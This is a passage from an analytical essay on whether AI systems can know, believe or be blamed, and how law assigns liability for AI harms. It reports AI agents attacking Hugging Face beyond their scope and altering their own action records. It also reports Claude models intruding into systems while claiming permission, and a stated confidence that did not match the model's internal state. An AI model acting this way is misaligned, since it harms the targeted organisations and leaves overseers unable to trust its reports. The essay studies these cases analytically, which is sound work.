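The investigators could not query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. For about 95% of the agents, they therefore had no way to rerun a transcript with one fact changed or to study activations. Their conclusions rest on the instructions, the reasoning text and the agents' actions. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed them to publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so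 many of the quotations are paraphrases, and readers can't check them against the original wording. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators worried that their account was therefore too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that the assistants had lied. Agents had also altered the action records in about 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small, obvious tests and little sign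 of interest in altering the reasoning text.

An assessor can be quite confident that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope, since several wrote that it was and some changed course because of it. It is less certain how many agents recognised this. Even if the classifiers had covered a random sample of 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought the attack was permitted, up to one agent in ten could still have thought so, at 95% confidence. To say what a particular agent recognised, the assessor would have to read that agent's transcript.

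## Systems with no single or stable point of view

An investigator can read an agent's transcript to find out what the agent took to be true, provided it took something to be true. In version C of the mushroom case, the agent may have had no view on whether the mushroom was edible, since the answer was "edible" in only six in ten samples.

A system can lack a point of view in four ways, each of which changes the question "what did it know?"

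- The model's answers vary between samples or wordings. An assessor then has to ask about one run, or about how often the model gives each answer.
- The model speaks as a character, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate. What the character knows may differ from what the model represents.
- Many instances each have part of the information. Someone has to decide whether they knew together what none of them knew alone.
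- Nothing in the system counts as a perspective. The question then has no answer, although an assessor can still find out what information the system received and how it affected the output.

### How much a model's answers vary

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave consistent answers about values. They used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and varied only whether the options appeared in ascending or descending order and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text.

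People's answers varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing how a question was presented often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The researchers had set the sampling randomness to zero, so the presentation caused most of the shift. An assessor who only repeated one prompt would have wrongly concluded that the models' answers were stable.

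In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters, with the letters in each pair rewritten to express opposite values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a short explanation before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling a model it was a hiring manager, a career coach or an applicant. Khan and colleagues think these roles should make no difference, though a coach and an employer might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

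In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about coherence. They made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

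They also fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the difference in average value into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two values are equal. The resulting probabilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In a separate test with free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

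These results are compatible with the instability that Khan and colleagues found, because combining many answers removes much of the variation between them. If a model always picked whichever option came first, each outcome would be chosen half the time, and the formula would record indifference. The formula also treats inconsistent choices as fluctuation around an underlying value. If a model called the mushroom "edible" six times in ten, the formula would record a slight leaning towards "edible", whether or not the model had any view.

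Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison across 11 countries and found unequal preferences when GPT-4o had to favour one side, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when they added that option. The unequal preferences alone are therefore weak evidence of a settled opinion. The "No preference" answers don't prove that the model values all lives equally either, since it may have learned that this is the acceptable answer.

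Both papers mostly concern values, on which a model's answers may be less stable than on facts. A model whose answers about the importance of religion vary may still give the same boiling point for water every time. An assessor therefore has to test the stability of the particular model on the kind of question at issue.

### Six "edible" answers in ten

In version C, the model might represent the mushroom as about 60% likely to be edible and vary its answers in roughly that proportion. Or it might not represent whether this mushroom is edible at all, and the split in its answers would reflect how often the word "edible" follows such questions in its training text. The woman's log would look the same in both cases, but further tests could distinguish them.

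| Test | About 60% confident | No opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability in several wordings | Figures near 60% | Figures that change with the wording |
| Replace the photograph with a blank image | The share of "edible" answers probably changes | It stays near 60% |
| Add a clear picture of gills typical of a poisonous species | The share falls | It hardly moves |
| Offer a choice of bets | A consistent switching point | No consistent switching point |

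In the last test, the tester has the model choose between a bet that wins a prize if the mushroom is edible and one that wins the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is red. A model that is 60% confident the mushroom is edible should bet on the mushroom when 50 of the 100 balls are red and on the urn when 70 are, however the tester words the offer.

No single row of the table is decisive. A model could write "60%" out of habit, and its answers to a blank image could stay near 60% because it represents most mushrooms people ask about as edible. Adding an "I can't tell" option wouldn't be decisive either, because someone who is 60% sure and someone with no idea might both choose it. It would, however, show whether the question's wording had forced an answer.

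A third possibility, if the model reasons before it answers, is that it forms different beliefs in different runs. All ten runs start from the same photograph and question, so the model's activations are practically identical until the program makes its first random pick. If the model answers in one word, it therefore represented the same thing before answering "edible" as before answering "poisonous". But if it reasons at length, an early pick may lead it to consider field mushrooms in one run and death caps in another, and its later reasoning may build on that. The model would then have a false belief in six runs and a true one in four. A tester can look for this by checking whether the reasoning, recipe and storage advice within each run agree with its answer. They might also agree because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so she should ask some of these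 questions from a point before the answer.

The assessor can estimate how often users receive the wrong answer even if no single answer expresses a view. If the true rate is 60% and 1,000 users send the same photograph, usually between 570 and 630 of them will be misinformed. Ten samples are too few to establish the rate, since six wrong answers in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A thousand samples would narrow the margin to about three percentage points either way.

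The difference matters more for judging blame. A model that was 60% confident had a reason to express doubt but didn't, and the assessor can use its implied 40% chance of poison in the blame formula. A model with no opinion has no estimate, so the assessor has to use the estimate a careful agent would have made.

### The character and the model

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), compare a chatbot to an actor who improvises. In one of their examples, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names one. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. It had never settled on an object, although the character it was playing claimed to have one in mind. On their account, the model keeps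 many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues.

This account makes the question "what did it know?" ambiguous, because "it" could mean the character or the model. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to play a medieval herbalist who thinks that all white mushrooms are wholesome, then sends a photograph of a death cap. The herbalist calls it good to eat. The character doesn't know that the mushroom is poisonous, but the model may well represent it as poisonous. Conversely, a chatbot that speaks as a professor of mycology may claim thirty years of field experience and still be unable to identify the species.

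A character's ignorance shouldn't excuse the system that plays it if the user might act on the answer. An actor who plays a poisoner hands over harmless coloured water, but a real person might follow a fictional herbalist's dangerous advice. If the model represents the danger, it can step out of the role to warn the user.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes the comparison with fiction further and treats our dealings with chatbots as make-believe, so that their outputs have meaning only within the pretense. People can still learn from those outputs, much as they learn from an instrument. A false reading from a pressure gauge can cause an explosion even though the gauge asserts nothing. On this account, we can still judge a chatbot's output harmful, but the account doesn't support accusing the chatbot of lying.

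The most familiar character is the assistant, which developers train into a model that has learned to continue all kinds of text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a view that training leaves this character underspecified and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its data.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model give 1,200 answers in each of 275 roles, then averaged the activations for each role. The averages differed most along a direction with ghosts and bards at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the reviewers and consultants.

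Shifting the activations away from that end changed the identity the model gave. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. With shifted activations, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

Ordinary conversations can have a similar effect. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant role in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message. The further it was from the assistant role, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and depended on the role. The angel and demon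 roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in *ContextEcho* and found that long working sessions also change the character. They copied a real programming session at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of equal length. A typical model said it had no preferences after the meaningless text, but after the real session it might name Python and explain why. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant, and 17 of the 23 models lost at least 0.30 points.

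The change often appeared at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. One short exchange reminding the model of its role reversed the change in nearly every model tested. Ding and colleagues describe this as a change in how the model answers and don't assume the model has a lasting self.

Neither study shows that a model's knowledge of facts changes with its character. Lu and colleagues found that the directions separating the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and they think the rest probably reflects content and wording. A model may therefore represent a mushroom similarly whether it speaks as a nurse or a pirate. But the character can affect which facts the model uses and how frankly it reports them, so an investigator who questions a model afterwards should do so within the original conversation.

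She should also be careful about asking a model to reconstruct someone else's view. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as a typical person from a given country. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. Improving the prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. A model told to answer "as the chatbot that spoke to the woman" may similarly make up that chatbot's view.

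### Which part of the system could know something

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or a particular machine. He calls this entity a quasi-agent. It has quasi-beliefs if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing things, whether or not it really believes them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart. Computers in several parts of the world may store and update the cart, but the customer has one cart with definite contents.

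Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account covers the mechanics of conversation but leaves out experience. That would be a serious gap in a theory of consciousness, but an assessor deciding whether a chatbot had received an allergy warning needs to know what the conversation contained.

Interpretationists, including Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, hold that a system believes and wants whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour. They can accept that a model plays many characters and still attribute beliefs to it in each conversation. In an exchange on pauldfr's newsletter, a commenter says much of the talk about personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. He suggests attributing beliefs to agents that are "roughly individuated by the conversation". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that our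 habit of attributing knowledge and beliefs to language models gives some support for doing so, though further evidence can overturn it.

In version C, further evidence may do that. A single word is very weak evidence of a belief, but if the woman's chatbot answered "edible" and went on to suggest a recipe, an interpretationist could say that it believed the mushroom was edible. However, the chatbot would have given the opposite answer in four out of ten samples of the same conversation, and a good interpretation has to fit what the system would have done as well as what it did.

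| Possible knower | What it could know in version C | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The single run | How it identified this mushroom, if it did | It may be too short to show a belief |
| The character | Whatever its role implies | The model may represent more or less than that |
| The trained model | General facts about fungi | It receives the photograph only through a run |
| The group of instances | Information combined from several runs | Separate conversations combine nothing |

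An assessor judging one answer should normally start with the single run, because that run received the photograph and produced the answer. The trained model is a better candidate than the run for holding stored knowledge, such as the fact that death caps are poisonous. It makes much less sense to say that the model knew about the woman's mushroom before she sent the picture.

An agent can lose information even within a single run. In 42 of the 57 working sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, the program had replaced earlier text with a summary to save space. A letter that an agent read in the morning may therefore no longer be available to it when it recommends a drug in the afternoon.

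### Knowledge spread over many instances

The problem of divided knowledge arose with companies long before it arose with AI systems. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The law required the bank to report such withdrawals, but the bank had not done so. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank of 31 violations, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that a company should not be able to plead ignorance on the grounds that no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

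Suppose a hospital uses one instance of a model to read incoming letters and another to recommend drugs. The first registers that a patient reacted badly to amoxicillin but doesn't pass this on, and the second recommends penicillin. Both instances store the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, because they are copies of the same model. They differ only in the input they have received. By the bank court's reasoning, the system as a whole knew that the patient was at risk.

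Critics find this too generous to prosecutors. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the decisions cited for collective knowledge were really about companies that had deliberately avoided finding out. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government add up what innocent employees knew to prove that a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly made false claims. Even in the bank case, the jury had to find separately that the bank had broken the law wilfully. Adding up employees' knowledge can show that an organisation had the relevant information, but not that anyone understood what it meant.

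Christian List and Philip Pettit set a higher standard in *Group Agency* (2011). They count a group as an agent if it is organised to form its own beliefs and goals and act on them. Its beliefs need not match those of most members. Suppose a service uses three instances to examine a mushroom and treats it as a death cap if it has both white gills and a ring on the stem.

| | White gills? | Ring? | Death cap? |
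|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the three instances accepts each of the two signs, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the service takes a separate vote on each sign and on the conclusion, it contradicts itself. If it votes only on the signs and draws the conclusion from the results, it will issue a warning that two of the three instances would not have given. To find out what the service concluded, an assessor has to examine how the surrounding program combined the instances' answers, because questioning each instance separately isn't enough.

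By this standard, the two hospital instances did not know about the risk together, because nothing connected them. The hospital may still be at fault for not connecting them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to a group agent, since they coordinated through a message board. But some stayed out of the attack, so the board's contents don't show what each agent accepted. The 1,000 separate chats about the mushroom are even less like a group agent, because combining them would produce a group that has concluded both that the mushroom is edible and that it is poisonous.

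### Whether such a system can be blamed

Even if an assessor treats the single run as the knower and finds that it represented the mushroom as poisonous, she still has to decide whether a run can be blamed. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that it can't. He holds that only an agent that commits itself to its actions can be morally responsible, which requires having thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and being able to treat its actions as its own. He compares a language model to a thermometer. A thermometer's readings mean something only to the people who read them, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake the thermometer has made.

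He adds that models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disavow their outputs. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, but a random pick from a list of probabilities is not a decision. This describes version C well, since nobody would say the chatbot chose to mislead the woman and spare the next user.

However, the argument about sampling proves less than the title suggests. An operator can turn the randomness off, and the model will then answer "edible" every time without becoming any more or less of an agent. Developers also now widely use reinforcement learning, which samples a model's outputs during training and rewards some of them, contrary to Keshet's claim that models do not sample their own outputs during training. His case therefore rests on the claim that nothing a model processes has meaning for the model itself. People who accept beliefs in the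 functional sense will ask what more he requires, and no test of behaviour could satisfy him.

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, because an agent can't understand what is wrong with hurting someone if nothing has ever hurt it. Her argument doesn't depend on stability, so a chatbot that identified every mushroom correctly would still not be a moral agent, though an erratic but sentient creature might be. An opponent could reply that a system which reliably predicts suffering, and treats it as a reason to stop, has all the understanding that good conduct requires. Véliz could answer that this is only a copy of concern, which is a reasonable description of a system that would predict stock prices just as readily.

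Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders took the opposite view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting and can change the rules by which it does so. They consider it a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. But they distinguish accountability from responsibility. People may hold a mindless agent accountable by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, without thinking it deserves blame. Much of their disagreement with Véliz is about the word "moral", since neither side thinks a mindless chatbot is at fault in the way a person could be.

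Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks it is a mistake to look for the right property inside the system. To be answerable, a speaker needs a place in a practice where others can challenge its claims, sanction it and withdraw their trust. He argues that only the human participants in present conversations have such a place, and that greater capability won't give one to a model. He leaves open whether future institutions could. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that until recently, anything that could give reasons could also answer for them, so nobody had to test for the two separately. One reply adds that language models can't make amends or pay penalties and have no continuing existence as a coherent thing. For example, the run that misled the woman may have ended long before she fell ill.

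Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, defend blaming AI systems without claiming that the systems are blameworthy. They consider only systems that have states that work like beliefs and goals and can act on them, which they think many current systems do. Toddlers meet those conditions too, so meeting them doesn't settle whether a system deserves blame. Altehenger and Menges ask whether blame would be useful even if it isn't deserved. They set aside retribution, because they reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself and doubt that blame can harm a machine. But blame can also change future behaviour, and they think it has enough uses of this kind to give us some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

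How well this works depends on who or what receives the blame. A user who tells a chatbot that its advice was reckless may get better advice for the rest of that conversation, because her criticism becomes part of the text the model works from. It usually does nothing for the next user, who starts a new run. The next 1,000 answers about the mushroom will change only if the complaint reaches someone who can retrain the model or stop it from identifying mushrooms.

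## Liability when no state of mind can be shown

The woman who ate the mushroom can sue the company that made the chatbot, but not the chatbot itself. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they can have no legal duties and bear no liability. A court therefore has to look at the people and companies around the system. Some verdicts require the court to find out what one of them knew or intended, but others require no finding about anyone's state of mind.

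### Who is to blame and who has to pay

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information, and that answering one does not settle the other.

Ordinary law often separates liability from blame. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, his employer usually has to pay, even if it hired and trained him with care. A mechanic who certifies brakes without looking at them is to blame even if they turn out to be sound, but in that case he owes nobody compensation.

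The paper also discusses whether the opacity of machine learning models prevents us from holding people accountable in either sense. Opacity seems to be a smaller obstacle to compensation. To decide who pays for the woman's treatment, a court has to establish what the chatbot answered, whether the answer contributed to her illness, and which company is liable for such losses. None of this requires examining the model's activations. If nobody establishes these points, she bears the loss. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that when it is unclear who is accountable, people will see harms from AI as unfortunate accidents, and victims will bear the cost of the "bad luck".

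### Levels of fault

States of mind matter most in criminal law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its Model Penal Code in 1962. Many American states have drawn on the code's four levels of fault. The table applies these levels to the mushroom case and adds strict liability, which requires no fault. The last column covers the hypothetical case in which a court could try the chatbot.

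| Level | What it requires | The developer's staff | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim to bring about the result | They wanted users to fall ill | It aimed at her illness |
| Knowledge | Practical certainty that the result will follow | They were practically certain that its answers would poison someone | It represented the mushroom as poisonous and was practically certain that she would eat it and fall ill |
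| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | They saw worrying test results and released it anyway | It represented a substantial chance of poison and ignored it |
| Negligence | Failure to notice such a risk when one should have | They skipped tests that a reasonable developer would have run | A careful system would have noticed the risk in the photograph |
| Strict liability | No state of mind | The company sold a defective product | Nothing about what it represented |

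Under the code, recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from acceptable conduct. A civil court needs only an ordinary lack of care.

The chatbot and its developer can have different levels of culpability. In version A, the chatbot may have acted knowingly, while its developer was merely careless or had taken every reasonable precaution. In version C, the chatbot might be reckless if it represented a 40% chance of poison, but at most negligent if it had no opinion.

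The code also covers people who avoid finding out. It treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. That exception would probably apply to Claude Mythos 5, which had written that the registry was simulated by the time it uploaded its package. If it believed this, it did not know in the code's sense that the registry was real, however strong the evidence that it was, and it was not consciously disregarding a risk. To call the upload reckless in this sense, an assessor would have to show that the model still represented the risk. Anthropic's evidence that the model's stated confidence did not match its internal state is relevant here, but it is weak.

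When a court judges the people behind an AI tool rather than the tool itself, it needs evidence about those people. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients. The families alleged that the company knew its tool for assessing care had a 90% error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a clinical guide. A court could learn whether managers knew of such an error rate from the company's emails and test records, but not from the tool's internal states.

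### When a crime requires intent

Most ordinary American criminal statutes require that the defendant acted "knowingly". According to Just Security, this means that he was aware of the facts that made his conduct criminal, even if he did not know it was unlawful. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The intrusions of July 2026 are hard to fit into such laws because Anthropic's staff did not know that Claude could reach the internet, so it is difficult to identify a person who intended the access.

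In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Act when the actor is an autonomous agent. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports several law firms as saying that no court has yet considered how to determine intent when a program rather than a human causes an intrusion. If a court attributed the model's own states to the company, it would have to decide how to interpret Claude Opus 4.7's answers that it had permission.

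A legislature could avoid this problem by punishing an earlier human act. Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether Britain should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. A prosecutor would then have to prove what the developer knew or should have known about the system before releasing it.

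### A programmer's knowledge in place of the program's

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how to assess knowledge when software made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange left the software with too few orders to calculate a price. It used a default price its programmer had entered, 10 bitcoin for one ether, and sold ether at roughly 250 times the market rate. The purchases were automatic too, because the exchange's system was closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

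Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. At common law this requires that one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and that the other knew of the mistake, but no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not chosen the default price knowing that someone would trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would recognise an error.

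The majority in the Singapore case relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Determinism would not be enough to extend the ruling to chatbots. A language model is also deterministic, or nearly so, when its sampling randomness is turned off, but its developers never considered this woman's mushroom or chose an answer for it. The programmer's state of mind was informative in Singapore because he had typed in the price. Mance's objective test would be easier to apply to a trained model.

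### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that objective standards should be the general rule. They hold that present AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so laws that require intention might leave nobody liable for harm done with these programs. They compare the program to a legal agent, who acts on behalf of a principal. In their view, the principals, who should answer for the risks, are the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI.

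The law already has two ways to impose liability without an actual intention. It can ascribe an intention. Tort law, for example, treats someone who was substantially certain that his act would cause an injury as if he had wanted the injury. It can also disregard intention and require reasonable care, as in negligence. Ayres and Balkin would use both. Courts would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a human would be liable only if he acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the law would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and deploy a program. A company could not reduce its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

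Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the reason for subjective standards, which depend on what the defendant actually thought, does not apply to AI programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for online threats unless he had some understanding that his words could frighten people, because fear of prosecution might otherwise deter lawful speech. An AI program, they say, has no political liberty to protect and does not fear prosecution.

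The proposal's two methods can produce different verdicts. Suppose the developer in version B tested its chatbot thoroughly but knew some rare species would still fool it. It might owe the woman nothing under a duty of reasonable care, but under the presumption the law would treat her illness as intended, because occasional poisoning was foreseeable. This could leave her worse off, since liability insurance commonly excludes injuries that the insured intended. The duty of reasonable care seems the better of the two methods.

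Gervais and Nay (2026) dispute the premise that AI agents lack intentions in any sense that matters to law. In *The Phantom Agent*, they draw on experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals and formed new strategies. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine, without making the system a legal person. This would preserve the difference between versions A and B, but it would again require evidence about what the model was trying to do. Ayres and Balkin can answer that their argument about liberty would still hold for a system with intentions, as long as it had no freedom of its own for the law to protect.

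Their approach also needs a human to sue. According to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. AI agents can act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that human intention is present at every layer of a machine learning system's design and deployment. Both claims can be true. If an anonymous user runs an agent on a rented server, somebody chose the agent's training objective, but the victim may never find the user, and the developer may have had no part in what the user did with the agent.

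### Defamation by chatbots

American courts have begun to test these ideas in defamation suits. A public figure who sues has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence.

ChatGPT told a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the resulting lawsuit, *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* describes two of the court's grounds. The court held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, because OpenAI warned users that answers might be inaccurate. It also found no negligence, after an expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

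Ayres and Balkin had used the Walters complaint as an example. They would compare the model to a defectively designed product, not a careless journalist, and a court would then ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care in choosing training data, testing and filtering. They add that a warning does not excuse a careless design. Under their approach, the evidence about OpenAI's place in the industry is relevant but can't be decisive. In a well-known 1932 American case, the court found that tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them.

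A German court took a different view of warnings in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Regional Court of Munich rejected this argument, treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction. German law does not require fault for such an injunction, so the court could order Google to stop making the claims without deciding what any person or model had known. Google challenged the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

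The Munich publishers had first sent Google a formal demand to stop. Such notices can also help a plaintiff who has to prove knowledge, because a company that has read one can no longer say it was unaware of the error. Mondaq advises plaintiffs' lawyers to collect evidence of notice and repeated errors.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products invented a criminal record and accusations of sexual assault against him. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that the judge had to accept his allegations as long as they were conceivable. One allegation was that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the same system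 he accused of constantly making things up.

Starbuck may also have to prove actual malice to win. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational" and describes a chatbot that allegedly "rats out" its maker. A chatbot's account of what Google knew would be poor evidence without corroboration, because it is another output of the same system, and nothing in how that system generates text ensures that the account reflects what Google's employees were thinking. Google's logs and messages could confirm or refute both the number of users and what Google allegedly knew.

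These cases are still few. In June 2026, the Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth American suits over AI libel. Both suits claim that AI summaries overstated what published documents said about a man sued by a regulator, which is a familiar complaint against newspapers.

### Product liability and the defence of autonomy

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law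 requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim when a system is opaque. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is likely to have caused her injury. The company can then try to disprove this. The organisations that Claude broke into could not use these rules, because they cover only individuals' losses, such as personal injury and damage to private property.

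It is less certain whether the woman could use them. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and courts have long been reluctant to treat advice as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two Americans needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating what they picked. The appeal court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot's false answer could be treated as wrong information, like the book's, or as a failure of the software that produced it.

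Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Developers could still use a system's autonomy as a defense by arguing that its behavior was unforeseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers do not foresee. The mushroom chatbot's developer could no longer argue that the chatbot made its own decision, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted the error. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a novel or obscure path from the system to the harm should not let developers escape negligence claims. Suppose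 the chatbot had learned to associate a photographer's watermark with edible species. Its developer might never have guessed this, but could easily have foreseen that the chatbot would sometimes misidentify a mushroom.

### A gap or an abundance of responsibility

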